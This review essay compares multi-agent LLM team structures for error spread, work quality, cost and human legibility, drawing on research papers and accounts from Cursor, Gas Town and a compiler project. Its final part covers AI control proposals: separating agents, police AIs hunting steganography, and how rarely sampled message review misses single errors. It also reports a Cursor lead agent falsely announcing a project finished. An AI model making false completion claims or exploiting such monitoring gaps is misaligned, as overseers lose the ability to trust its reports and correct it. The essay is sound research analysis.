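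### Faulty workers and faulty managers

Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) reported an early result in favour of hierarchies in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. They tested six frameworks running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which are now very old models. Two were chains, two were flat structures in which agents talked back and forth, and two were hierarchies. They made one agent faulty at a time by changing either its role description or some of its messages.

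Adding errors reduced performance on coding, mathematics, translation and text evaluation by an average of 5.5% in the hierarchies, 10.5% in the flat teams and 23.7% in the chains. The study's conclusion gives larger losses for the hierarchies, 12.1% and 9.2% for the two ways of adding errors, but the three structures ranked in the same order for both models and both methods.

The main comparison tested only the kind of error that a hierarchy handles well. In the hierarchies, the faulty agent was a debater or a solver, never the judge or critic that produced the final result. Huang and colleagues also attribute the hierarchies' resilience to a superior that received several versions of the answer from agents working on the same sub-task. In the refund team, only coder A writes the payment code, so the architect has no second version to compare it with. In this respect, the team resembles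 the chains.

The chains also did much better once their agents checked each other. In one three-agent chain, a faulty coder reduced the score on programming problems from 76.2% to 43.3%. Huang and colleagues then instructed the agents to challenge what they received and added an inspector that corrected messages. The score rose to 75.0% with the same sequence of roles.

A smaller test compared faults at lower and higher levels of the hierarchy. MetaGPT solved 26.8% of the problems with a faulty engineer and 22.0% with a faulty product manager. Camel, a two-agent framework, solved 29.3% when the agent doing the work was faulty and 25.3% when the agent giving instructions was. Both differences are in the direction the seven-agent model predicts, but they amount to only seven or eight problems out of 164.

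Newer work also finds that the failures that remain in a hierarchy tend to start near the top. *Organizational Principles Enable Collective Intelligence in Embodied AI* (2026) compares hierarchical teams with four other systems on tasks that involve acting in a physical environment. Poor execution by workers accounted for 51% to 65% of failures in the other systems and for 13% to 21% in the hierarchies, where a larger share came from errors in allocating tasks and adapting plans. That share is larger partly because the shares must add up to 100%. The hierarchies also succeeded more often overall, so the larger share doesn't mean they had more top-level failures.

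*Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation* (2026) describes three real experiments at an X-ray facility. The lead agent introduced more errors than any other participant, though it caught many of them itself. In two of the three experiments, the person on the team caught about as many of other participants' errors as the lead agent did. In one case, the person noticed that the measurements had drifted towards the wrong crystal structure, and the agents then found the bias in how they had collected the data. The person compared the output with what made physical sense, without having a better view of the agents' messages.

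### Do fewer channels also block correct answers?

A sparsely connected team might limit the spread of errors simply because its agents share little information of any kind. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, using six GPT-3.5 agents with different roles to answer multiple-choice questions. On 500 questions that the team had answered correctly, they made one agent give a wrong answer. On another 500 that the team had got wrong, they gave one agent the right answer. They repeated this for networks ranging from full sharing to a chain and recorded how often the team's final answer changed.

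The measured effect of wrong answers was up to 19% lower in the chain than under full sharing, but the effect of right answers was 10.5% higher under full sharing. The team was most accurate with a moderate number of links. Networks designed by two learning methods were no more accurate than random ones of moderate density, and *Do We Need Complex Topology Control?* (2026) also argues for simple random routing.

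On a rough estimate, sparse channels suppress correct information almost as much as errors. The two percentages seem to suggest that fewer channels block errors more than correct answers, but the measure divides each agent's influence by the square root of its number of links, which understates how strongly agents influence the result under full sharing. If the percentages are relative changes and all six agents are equally influential, removing this adjustment makes a planted error about 2.2 times as likely to change the result under full sharing as in the chain, and a planted correct answer about 2.0 times as likely.

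*Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) found another way for a chain to lose correct information. In the main experiment, which had no planted errors, two or three models took turns writing about subjects such as photosynthesis and the Roman Empire. Each saw the original question and all earlier answers. The researchers split the answers into single claims and compared these with reference facts. Their hallucination score, which is higher when the facts support the claims less well, fell from 0.42 after the first agent to 0.27 after the third.

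Of the claims tracked from one agent to the next, the later agent corrected 35%, weakened 19%, left 21% as unsupported as before and made 7% worse. In another 15% of cases, it deleted the claim or wrongly changed a true one. Average factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769.

Much of this improvement may come from the models rather than the chain. Each model's average matches the average for one position, which implies that GPT-5.3 always went first and Llama 3 70B, which had the lowest hallucination score, always went third. Jamshidi and colleagues also tried other orders. Chains that ended with GPT-5.3 had hallucination scores of 0.33 and 0.34, compared with 0.42 for GPT-5.3 alone, so more than half of the improvement remains. Their accuracy stayed at 0.79, so the small loss of accuracy seems to depend mainly on which model writes last. The study did not compare chains with a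 tree or full sharing.

### When a message goes missing

The strongest evidence against hierarchies comes from faults in message delivery. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran agent teams more than 29,000 times on 100 tasks while software lost, delayed or damaged messages between agents. Flat teams completed 53.0% of their tasks, compared with 3.3% for chains and 3.2% for hierarchies.

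Nearly all of the difference between the three structures arose when the fault affected the evidence meant for the agent that had to verify the work or make the final decision. Flat teams' success rate was about 67 percentage points higher when the message carrying this evidence was lost and about 42 points higher when it was corrupted. The deciding agent in a flat team could often get the evidence by another path, whereas the other two structures had only one. When the fault affected a request for work or the result of a tool, all three structures did about equally well.

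Structure also mattered more than the choice of model. Switching to a flat team rescued 19% to 27% of failed runs, while switching to another model rescued less than 5%. A mechanism for recovering evidence helped only if the fault had left at least one path unaffected. An overseer who wants to keep a reporting line could therefore give its final reviewer direct access to the original evidence, which adds one channel instead of opening all of them.

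Overall, 21% of failures with complete records gave no immediate sign that anything was wrong. The share was 76% when a message arrived with part of its content missing. A readable message that lacks one condition looks much like a complete one.

### What "error amplification" measures

Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, while a central orchestrator limits this to 4.4 times. They tested 260 combinations of model, task set and architecture with equal computing budgets, without planting any errors. The tasks included web research, financial analysis and software repair, and the models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

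The study has two definitions of error amplification. At the level of tasks, it is the team's failure rate divided by a single agent's, and Kim and colleagues put this at roughly 1.1 to 1.3. The much larger figures are at the level of traces, the records of what the agents did. They estimate, from the tokens in those records, how much extra work failures of coordination caused. The last column below divides each architecture's average failure rate by the single agent's:

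| Architecture | Trace-level amplification | Tasks completed | Failures relative to one agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 1.0 | 46.6% | 1.00 |
| Independent agents | 17.2 | 37.0% | 1.18 |
| All-to-all | 7.8 | 47.7% | 0.98 |
| Orchestrator with some peer links | 5.1 | 45.2% | 1.03 |
| Orchestrator only | 4.4 | 46.3% | 1.01 |

The figure of 17.2 doesn't mean that independent agents gave 17 times as many wrong answers. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) proves that if n agents do separate parts of a task, each fails independently with the same probability, and nobody checks the parts, then the team is at most n times as likely to fail as one agent. The teams in Kim and colleagues' main comparison had no more than four agents, so under these assumptions 17.2 can't be a ratio of failure rates.

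The 17.2 figure is also weak evidence of how errors spread, because the independent agents had no contact with one another and could not pass errors on. A final step joined their outputs without comparing them. The contrast with the orchestrator is therefore about whether anyone checks the work. When Kim and colleagues controlled for other measures of coordination, trace-level amplification had no significant effect on performance (p = 0.66).

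Their breakdown by type of error is more useful for comparing an orchestrator with all-to-all contact. The rate of contradictions was 9.1% with an orchestrator, 11.5% with all-to-all contact and 16.8% with independent agents. For omitted context, the rates were 8.3%, 11.2% and 24.1%. The rate of accumulated numerical errors was 18.3% with either an orchestrator or all-to-all contact, and 26.4% in teams that combined the two. Teams with an orchestrator therefore had slightly fewer of the errors that a reader can spot by comparing texts, but just as many of those that can only be found by redoing the calculations.

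### Errors that nobody planted

In ordinary work, the agent that makes an error is often the one that repairs it. *MASIF* (2026) classifies how teams dealt with errors at intermediate steps. The agent responsible corrected 20.3% of them and worked around another 14.3%. An orchestrator redirected the work after 9.8%, and another agent without a managing role repaired 1.4%. Many of the remaining errors were trivial. The low repair rate among colleagues is a reason not to rely on redundancy alone. Later agents caught many more errors in Ma and colleagues' discount experiment, but there the sales agent was assigned to decide whether the email should go out.

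Agents also overlook corrections that are already available. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) traces errors in failed runs back to their origin. In 90% of 29 runs by Magentic-One, a framework with a central orchestrator, the record contained evidence against the error, but no agent used it. The orchestrator noted trouble in its progress log in 41% of the runs, usually because the agents were repeating themselves, but no effective response followed.

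The same study suggests that the type of error affects how far it travels. A fabricated fact took a median of 5 steps to produce a visible symptom, a bad decision took 6, and a misread observation took 8.5. Only ten of the errors were misread observations, so the difference is uncertain. It is plausible, though, because an agent that misreads a real document can still cite it, and a later agent may accept the citation without opening the document.

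Planted errors also differ in how easily other agents notice them. When a random fault drops a message or breaks a line of code, the recipient may notice that something is missing or that the program doesn't run. Huang and colleagues found that logic errors in code did more damage than syntax errors. In three of their six frameworks, performance improved when the researchers increased the share of bad lines in a message from 40% to 60%, because other agents noticed the errors and asked for corrections.

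A confident falsehood, such as the wrong answers in Shen, Liu and colleagues' experiment, gives no such signal, so the recipient has to already know it is false or check it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) points out that when agents hand off work in ordinary language, a wrong output can be expressed in more ways that seem valid.

If a manager misreads the task, as when the refund team's manager writes 14 days instead of 30 in the brief, the error is even harder to catch when later agents see only the brief. Huang and colleagues came closest to testing this with a faulty product manager, but they tried it in only one chain. Results for faulty workers or false claims from equals can't show how well a tree would handle a manager's error.

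A team that discusses an error in order to correct it can also be scored as spreading it. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes an experiment in which three agents planned a trip and one of them had the wrong destination. The judging model counted other agents' reports of this mistake as new mistakes. Xie and colleagues avoided this problem by not counting statements that rejected the planted claim.

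### Where the studies agree

The studies don't agree on a best topology:

| Study | What went wrong | Least affected | Most affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | A faulty worker | Hierarchy | Chain |
| Shen, Liu and colleagues | A planted wrong answer | Chain | Full sharing |
| Niu and colleagues | A planted false claim | Ring | Both denser networks |
| Xie and colleagues | A planted false statement | Layers with sideways links | Hub with spokes |
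| Zhou and colleagues | Lost or damaged messages | Flat team | Hierarchy and chain |
| Kim and colleagues, trace level | Natural errors | Orchestrator only | Independent agents |

The results for chains look contradictory, and the survey *Multi-Agent Debate Strategies* (2026) describes chains as prone to spreading errors. The results probably differ because later agents could find out more for themselves in some studies than in others. Shen, Liu and colleagues gave every agent the question, so an agent in the chain could reject its predecessor's answer and work out its own. In Huang and colleagues' chains, later agents depended on the code they received, and in Zhou and colleagues' chains, they depended on evidence that might never reach them.

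The word "hierarchy" also covers different arrangements. In Huang and colleagues' hierarchies, a superior compared several attempts at the same work, while in those of Zhou and colleagues, the final agent received its evidence by a single path. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the same distinction, noting that an error can stay local if an orchestrator compares its workers' results with independent evidence, but reaches the whole team if the orchestrator sends every worker the same false premise.

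The better results all came from teams in which an agent had a second route to the evidence and compared what arrived by each route. This suggests using a reporting line with a few extra channels from the original sources to the tester and the reviewer, though none of these experiments compared that exact design with full sharing.

*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends testing a team structure by introducing deliberate faults instead of judging it from a diagram. For the refund team, an overseer could change 30 days to 14 in coder A's context in one trial and in the manager's brief in another. The tester should catch the first error, but it can catch the second only if it receives the shop's requirements unaltered.

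## What structure does to the quality and cost of the work

Developers won't keep a restriction for the sake of oversight if it ruins the work. A restriction may also improve the work, or at least make it cheaper. In Kim and colleagues' comparison, teams with an orchestrator completed almost exactly as many tasks as single agents. Other experiments showed large gains or losses, but most of them also changed things other than what the agents could see.

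### A company hierarchy against a flat team

*OrgAgent* (Wang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of organizing the same set of agents, a hierarchy and a flat team. The hierarchy has three layers. In the governance layer, three agents acting as company executives plan the work, choose the workers' skills and decide how much effort to spend on the question. In the execution layer, a drafter writes an answer. If the plan calls for it, a reviewer checks the draft and a specialist helps with difficult parts. In the compliance layer, one agent puts the answer into the form the test requires, and another checks the format. In the flat team, all of these agents except the format checker work as equals for up to three rounds and share the whole conversation.

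The teams took three tests. MuSiQue asks questions whose answers depend on facts from several paragraphs, and MuSR asks about long stories such as murder mysteries. SQuAD 2.0 asks about a short passage, but the passage doesn't answer every question, and the right response is then to say so. The last column shows how many fewer tokens the hierarchy used than the flat team:

| Test | Model | One agent | Flat team | Hierarchy | Tokens saved |
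|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | GPT-5 mini | 51.3 | 50.3 | 69.0 | 60% |
| MuSiQue | GPT-OSS-120B | 38.0 | 48.4 | 57.6 | 52% |
| MuSiQue | Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5 | 14.6 | 32.6 | 76% |
| MuSR | GPT-5 mini | 29.0 | 62.5 | 64.8 | 46% |
| MuSR | GPT-OSS-120B | 50.7 | 69.0 | 59.5 | 53% |
| MuSR | Llama 3.1 8B | 10.3 | 37.4 | 34.0 | 77% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | GPT-5 mini | 31.3 | 28.8 | 63.4 | 79% |
| SQuAD 2.0 | GPT-OSS-120B | 26.6 | 31.1 | 63.1 | 75% |
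| SQuAD 2.0 | Llama 3.1 8B | 24.9 | 28.2 | 44.8 | 77% |

The hierarchy beat the flat team in seven of the nine comparisons and always used fewer tokens. With GPT-OSS-120B, it doubled the flat team's score on SQuAD 2.0 but scored almost ten points lower on MuSR. It still used between 4 and 22 times as many tokens as a single agent.

### How much of the gain comes from restricted information?

The study never varies what the agents can see while keeping everything else the same, so the gains may have other sources. One is abstention. On SQuAD's unanswerable questions, the flat team with GPT-OSS-120B never declined to answer, while the hierarchy declined 37% of the time. Only declining earns marks on such a question, and it earns full marks. If a third of the test questions were unanswerable, as in the full dataset, abstention contributed about 12 points of the hierarchy's 32-point gain. If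 half were unanswerable, it contributed about 18. Under the same assumptions, abstention contributed only 7 to 10 points of the 35-point gain with GPT-5 mini.

Wording probably explains much of the rest. On answerable questions, SQuAD and MuSiQue score an answer by how much its words overlap with the reference answer's. Suppose the reference is "30 days" and an agent replies with a correct ten-word sentence that contains both words. The reply includes all of the reference's words, but only a fifth of the reply's words appear in the reference, so the score, the harmonic mean of 1 and 0.2, is 0.33. In the hierarchy, the final answer comes from an agent whose only job is to put it in the required form. The flat team includes the same agent, but as one of seven equals.

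Llama 3.1 8B by itself got only 10% of MuSR's multiple-choice questions right, while guessing gets about a third right. Many of its answers were probably in a format that the scoring didn't accept.

The hierarchy lost with two of the three models on MuSR, which gives no credit for abstaining and no partial credit for overlapping words, so there is little evidence that restricting information improved the agents' reasoning. The restriction may have made them worse at combining clues from a long story, though the study doesn't test that either.

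The token savings are more convincing, but they also have two sources. Agents in the hierarchy read less of each other's conversation, and fewer of them work on each question, because the governance layer can leave out the reviewer and the specialist. The strictest setting used 1,539 tokens per SQuAD question with GPT-OSS-120B, less than half as many as the standard setting, and still scored far above the flat team. A flat team might also use far fewer tokens if it could leave out members it didn't need.

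### Agents that work in a line

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Like the critics of the "phantom bureaucracy", Dochkina argues that assigned roles copy human limits that agents don't have. The study compared four coordination protocols, first in a pilot with eight copies of GPT-4.1 mini:

| Protocol | What an agent sees of the others before it acts | Who chooses its role | Pilot score |
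|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | The coordinator's assignment | The coordinator | 0.640 |
| Sequential | The finished outputs of all earlier agents | The agent | 0.724 |
| Broadcast | The roles the others intend to take | The agent | 0.510 |
| Shared | The roles agents took in earlier tasks | The agent | 0.503 |

A judging model rated each solution from 1 to 4 on accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use, and the score is the sum of these ratings divided by 16. Dochkina then tested the two best protocols, sequential and coordinated, on longer planning tasks with teams of 16 agents. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the sequential teams scored 0.875 and the coordinated teams 0.767. The gap was similar with DeepSeek v3.2 (0.829 against 0.738) and GLM-5 (0.800 against 0.713).

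The winning protocol restricts the channels between agents. The harness fixes the order of the agents, and each agent sees only its predecessors' finished outputs, not their reasoning or any work by later agents. A visibility table for 16 agents has 240 cells, and the sequential protocol fills 120 of them. The protocol resembles Yan's original advice to run agents one after another, except that he wanted each agent to see the complete history.

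The coordinator's assignments filled only 15 cells because its workers acted in parallel without seeing each other's results. Sequential agents therefore had much more information about the current task. They could also choose their own roles, so either difference could explain their advantage. The comparison didn't include a sequential team with assigned roles, which would have separated the two effects.

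The Shared protocol's poor result also isn't evidence against full sharing, because its agents couldn't see what the others were doing. They could read the history of roles from earlier tasks, but they all acted at once, so several often took the same role. Agents could see the most of their team's current work under the sequential protocol, so the experiment is better evidence for giving agents their colleagues' results than for removing structure.

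There is some reason to doubt the scores. Dochkina generated the tasks artificially, and no person rated the solutions. In another part of the study, GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.971 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.689 in the same arrangement, although Sonnet is a much stronger model. Dochkina attributes Sonnet's low score to the fixed structure, but the judge may also have preferred a certain style of answer.

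When agents work in a line, an overseer can easily follow the order and see where each agent's output fits. But the first agent's mistake reaches all 15 others, and Dochkina tested only what happens when agents disappear or change models, not when one of them is wrong. Working in turns is also slow, because the last of a hundred agents has to wait for the other 99.

### Discussions that dilute the right answer

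Open discussion can also lead a team away from a correct answer that every member has read. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) studied teams of four agents with no assigned roles. Each agent first gave its own opinion, then all four discussed the problem for four rounds, and a majority vote decided the answer.

Some of the tasks came from research on human teams. In one, astronauts who have crash-landed on the Moon must rank 15 items by how much they need them. In another, survivors of a yacht fire do the same. The researchers gave one agent the official experts' reasoning about every item and measured error as the distance between a ranking and the official one. The team's error was larger than that of the informed agent working alone, by 79% on the Moon task and 56% on the yacht task. When the researchers told the team which agent was the expert, the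 gaps were 82% and 59%, so a failure to recognize the expert doesn't explain them.

In one transcript of a Moon discussion, the expert explained that the portable heater should stay low on the list because the crew would be on the sunlit side and their suits controlled the temperature. Another agent acknowledged this but proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. Teams that compromised more had larger errors relative to the expert (r = 0.55 on the Moon task), and teams whose members deferred more had smaller ones (r = −0.44). Errors also grew as teams went from two agents to four and eight. If the refund team behaved this way, a tester that had read the 30-day rule might face five colleagues who believed it was 14 days, and the team would compromise on 22.

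Compromise also protected the teams from sabotage. When the researchers gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the result, the team's performance hardly fell. These teams consisted of Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both now very old models. Shen, Liu and colleagues found that sparse channels weaken both errors and correct answers, and open discussion seems to do the same when agents give every opinion some weight.

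The researchers also gave teams of stronger models, up to GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, 100 questions from each of five standard tests. The last column shows how often at least one agent would have been right:

| Test | Best single model | Team not told who the expert is | Team told | At least one right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.5% | 86% | 86% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 78% | 76% | 83% | 88.8% |
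| SimpleQA | 52% | 51% | 60% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 29% | 28% | 36% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 73.5% | 63% | 75% | 79.0% |

In Pappu and colleagues' experiments on Humanity's Last Exam, the team that was not told who its experts were fell 41.1% short of an ideal that always picks an agent with the right answer. The team that was told fell 24% short. The paper mistakenly presents the 41.1% as the largest shortfall for teams that were told. Uninformed teams scored at most two points below the best single model on four of the five tests and about ten points below it on MATH-500. Informed teams beat that model on four of the five. A real harness couldn't tell teams who their experts are, because that would require knowing in advance which agent was best at each question.

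So the harm came more from how the agents decided than from what they could see. A reporting line can leave the decision to the agent with the best evidence, as when a failed test blocks the refund code however many coders disagree. The study didn't test this arrangement, but it recommends explicit roles for current models. The arrangement works only if someone assigns the authority correctly beforehand. If the shop gives the veto to an agent with the wrong requirements, the other agents can't outvote it.

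### What Cursor tried, dropped and kept

Companies and developers have also described their experience with teams far larger than those in most experiments. The most detailed accounts come from Cursor, which makes a programming tool. *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* (Lin) describes the company's attempt to have hundreds of agents build a web browser from scratch. At first, all the agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file, which an agent had to lock before changing it. Agents often forgot to release the lock, and twenty of them worked at the speed of two or three. Replacing the locks reduced the waiting, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, and none took responsibility for the whole browser.

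In the next design Lin describes in *Towards self-driving codebases*, a planner wrote a complete plan, a lead agent assigned it to workers, and a judge decided whether to run another round. This improved coordination, but each round lasted until its slowest worker finished, and the team couldn't change the plan when it discovered a problem. Cursor then combined the planner and the lead. The combined agent had about ten duties, including research, code review and merging, and it began to stop at random, do the workers' jobs itself and announce that the project was finished when it wasn't.

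The design that lasted is a tree with very few communication channels. A root planner divides the goal and can pass a part to a subplanner, which can divide it further. Planners write no code. A worker receives one task, works on its own copy of the repository and never communicates with other workers. When it finishes, it sends one report to the planner that requested the task. The report includes the worker's concerns, discoveries and any deviations from the task, so the planner receives some of the information that the result alone would omit.

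Cursor removed two checks that an overseer would probably have wanted. One was an integrator, an agent that reviewed and merged all the work, because it held up hundreds of workers. The other was a rule that the code had to be fully correct before every commit (a saved change to the project). Under that rule, a single typing error could stop the whole team, and many agents would leave their own tasks to fix it and interfere with each other. Without the rule, the error rate stayed small and steady, according to Lin, who suggests a final round of repairs before release. Before then, other agents may build on faulty code.

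### A hierarchy with more channels

The browser fell far short of finished software. Later in 2026, Cursor tested a new version of its harness against the old one, as Lin describes in *Agent swarms and the new model economics*. Both versions had to write a copy of SQLite, a widely used database program, from its 835-page manual, using the same models and without access to the original code or the internet. After four hours, the new version passed between 73% and 85% of a hidden test suite, depending on the models, and the old version passed between 11% and 77%. Every run of the new version eventually passed all the tests.

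Both versions had planners and workers. The old one failed mostly where planners had no way to communicate. Two planners that didn't know about each other would build the same component in different ways. In the run with the model Grok 4.5, the old version's project grew to 54 packages, including three separate ones for the database language SQL, while the new version settled on nine. Conway's law predicts something similar for teams that divide a design without being able to discuss it. The old run also produced over 70,000 conflicts between agents' changes in less than two hours, while the new one produced fewer than a thousand in four hours.

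Cursor's changes let planners share more with each other without making every conversation visible. Planners record their decisions in shared design documents, and code that depends on a decision contains a compiler-checked reference to the document. An agent may change code outside its task if it leaves a comment explaining why, and agents whose code breaks as a result can read the comment. The agents also record discoveries in a short guide that the harness loads into every new agent's context. This guide carries the usual risk of a shared file.

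The new version also restores some gates in a less restrictive form. A neutral agent resolves conflicting changes, but unlike the old integrator, it doesn't have to handle the rest of the work. Cursor also tried giving some reviewers the worker's whole transcript, some only its output, and some only the codebase. No single view was enough to catch everything, and Lin suspects that combining them did much to maintain quality. Cursor introduced all these changes together, along with new version control software, so it's impossible to tell from the results how much each one contributed.

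Another way a hierarchy can save money is by having cheaper models carry out a detailed brief. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the planner and Cursor's Composer 2.5 as the worker, the project cost $1,339, including $411 for the workers. With GPT-5.5 in both roles, it cost $10,565. The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding* reports that Opus 4.8 working alone cost $5,153, although Cursor graded that run only informally. The savings depend on model prices as well as structure. When the more expensive Fable 5 did the planning, the planning cost slightly less than with Opus 4.8, but the workers used several times as many tokens, and the project cost $2,234.

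### Teams without a manager and teams with many

Anthropic's compiler project got much further than Cursor's first team of equal agents. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 that worked for two weeks without an orchestrator. They wrote a 100,000-line compiler that can build the Linux operating system, for just under $20,000. Each agent worked in a separate copy of the repository and claimed a task by adding a small text file to it. If two agents claimed the same task, the version control software rejected the second claim, so the agents didn't have to manage a shared lock correctly.

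Tests replaced most of the work a manager would otherwise do. As long as there were hundreds of separate failing tests, each agent could choose one and fix it. This stopped working when the agents tried to compile Linux, because all 16 hit the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's changes. Carlini, rather than the agents, found a way to divide the problem. He had an existing compiler, GCC, compile most of the Linux files and gave only the rest to the agents' compiler, so each agent could look for a different bug in a different set of files.

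Carlini also added a gate late in the project, after new features had begun to break old ones. Each change then had to pass automatic tests before it could enter the main version. The tests had to be nearly perfect, or the agents would solve the wrong problem. Few projects have tests that good. The refund team could check its arithmetic against an older payment system, but it probably could not check whether its page treats customers fairly.

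Gas Town, Steve Yegge's fourth orchestrator in a year, took the opposite approach. *Welcome to Gas Town* (January 2026) describes a harness for 20 to 30 coding agents with seven kinds of worker, several of which mainly supervise others. A "witness" helps workers that are stuck, a "deacon" keeps the whole system running, and another agent checks on the deacon every five minutes. A "refinery" merges all changes one at a time. Even so, the agents fixed some bugs two or three times and lost other fixes entirely, and Yegge warned that the system was very expensive and needed constant human attention.

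Yegge expected better models to solve these problems. In *The Future of Coding Agents*, also from January, he predicted that models would play their roles naturally by the middle of the year. But by his later account, quoted in Willison (2026), Gas Town "fell apart at the seams" with the newer Opus 4.7. The model kept finding more things to adjust in Gas Town itself and never started on other work. Yegge also admitted that he had only used Gas Town to build Gas Town. He didn't give up on orchestration, though, and by May he had moved his own work to a successor, according to *Welcome to Gas City* (Yegge, 2026).

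### Do better models need less structure?

Dochkina argues that only models above a certain capability threshold benefit from organizing themselves. In eight-agent teams, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 when the agents chose their own roles and 0.574 when the roles were assigned. GLM-5 scored 0.519 with chosen roles and 0.574 with assigned ones. If this pattern holds, imposing structure on sufficiently capable models makes their work worse.

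Two models and a gain of 0.02 are weak evidence for a threshold. GLM-5 also chose its own roles under the sequential protocol, where it clearly beat the coordinated teams, and so did GPT-4.1 mini in the pilot. Weaker models seem able to choose a useful role when they can see what the other agents have finished. The threshold Dochkina describes may therefore depend as much on the information agents receive as on their ability.

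*OrgAgent* shows no sign either that the benefit declines as models get stronger. On SQuAD 2.0, the hierarchy scored 17 points higher than the flat team with Llama 3.1 8B, the weakest model, and 32 and 35 points higher with the other two. But abstention and formatting account for an unknown share of these gains, and all three models are much weaker than those of late 2026.

The engineering accounts suggest that better models need less of some kinds of structure. Cursor dropped its judge because agents had become reasonably good at following instructions to the end. Opus 4.6 built the compiler without a manager, while most earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. But a new model can also fit an existing structure worse, as with Gas Town. Cursor gave up on using GPT-5.6 Sol in the SQLite test because the model followed the prompts more literally and fell into runaway loops.

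Greater ability also doesn't give an agent facts it has never seen, as Heng's experiments showed, or make two planners aware of each other. Cursor's old harness had too little coordination, even with a strong model, Fable 5, as the planner. It eventually passed every SQLite test, as the new harness did, but its database engine had 64,305 lines of code, compared with 9,908 in the new one. A person who wanted to understand the old version would have had more than six times as much to read.

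## Whether people can follow what the team did

Someone investigating a team's mistake has to find the agent that made it, see what information that agent had, and work out why nobody stopped it. Years before today's agent teams existed, writers on AI safety argued that restricting communication between AI systems would make this easier. Researchers have since measured how well language models can investigate a team's failures, but they have done much less to measure how well people can.

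### The case for written channels

In *AGIs as collectives*, Richard Ngo (2020) imagined an artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system that matches people across most kinds of mental work) made of many cooperating members. He suggested that limiting how much information the members can exchange might make the system easier to interpret. People can intercept and study a message between two members, but they can barely read the numbers inside a neural network. Ngo's next post, *Safer sandboxing via collective separation*, proposed separating the members to make containment safer.

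The idea resembles the sociologist Max Weber's account of bureaucracy. Weber held that every act of a true bureaucracy has an identifiable reason, because officials either apply a rule or weigh ends against means. He also warned that a bureaucracy can serve any interest, so an orderly process doesn't guarantee a good purpose.

The blog post *Bureaucracy of AIs* describes a design of this kind. Manager AIs divide a problem, problem solvers work on the parts, collators combine the results, and inspectors check everyone's work. "Police" AIs look for encrypted messages and for messages hidden inside other messages (steganography). All messages stay unencrypted, and people read a small percentage of them. The post concedes that bureaucracies are inefficient, but argues that people deliberately accept some of the inefficiency because it makes bureaucracies easier to control.

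*The Open Agency Model* (Drexler, 2023) gives the argument that best fits current agent teams. When a single agent both plans and acts, its plan can stay inside the model, where people may be unable to read it. In an open agency, some models propose plans, others criticize them to help people choose, and different agents carry out the steps. The proposing model therefore has to output its plan in a form that other components can act on. Drexler expects that people will often be able to read it too, and notes that a poorly explained plan is a good candidate for rejection. His follow-up, *Role Architectures*, adds that people want to divide work into roles partly to get legible solutions.

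The architect's tickets in the refund team work this way. Coder B can't build the page unless a ticket describes it, so the ticket exists whether or not anyone plans an audit. But the ticket only has to contain enough for another component to act on it. Coder B can build a page with a 30-day limit without knowing why the limit is 30 days, so the architect doesn't need to write the reason down.

### Objections at the time

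Critics first objected to the cost. JustisMills, who helped edit *Bureaucracy of AIs*, pointed out that a lab would have to run dozens of copies of a model and fit each to its role, while a competitor ran just one. The post's author accepted this. A commenter on Drexler's essay doubted that open agencies would be fast or cheap enough for much of the work people want from AI, and another guessed that they would need 10 to 20 times as much hardware. The extra tokens that the *OrgAgent* hierarchy later used were in line with that guess.

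JustisMills also expected that people could read only a uselessly small share of the messages. If they read a random share f, and m messages reveal a problem, they see at least one with probability 1 − (1 − f)^m. Someone who reads 1% of the messages has a 39% chance of seeing a problem that shows up in 50 of them, but only a 1% chance if it shows up in one. Random reading can therefore reveal a habit, such as agents regularly ignoring objections, but it will usually miss a single wrong number. The post's author replied that people could read a much larger share during training, when the AIs wouldn't know whether the problem they were working on was real.

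Another objection was that a group can pursue goals that no member has. A commenter on Drexler's essay argued that even if every agent is mostly well behaved, the group as a whole is under strong pressure to get a larger budget. A second commenter answered that deception leaves a record in the log, and that people will stop using a model once they catch it lying. This answer assumes that the problem appears in some message. In the AI organizations study, ethical constraints often disappeared because nobody wrote them into a ticket, so a person reading the tickets would have had to notice what was missing.

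Ngo defended his general approach by saying that the main arguments for danger from AGI depend on properties such as agency, unbounded goals and a lack of interpretability, so weakening these properties makes a system safer. Wei Dai, another commenter, replied that AGI could go wrong in many separate ways, so it made little sense to call a system safer just because it was less agentic. Legibility has the same limit, because a person who can read about a mistake still has to notice it in time and have the power to stop it.

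### Short messages and private codes

Donald Hobson, commenting on Ngo's post, pointed out that narrow channels have two opposite effects, one of which helps an observer. If two AIs have one bit of vital information and gigabytes of slightly useful information to exchange, and the channel carries only one bit, an observer knows that this bit is the important one. A length limit on tickets could similarly force the architect to include only the essentials.

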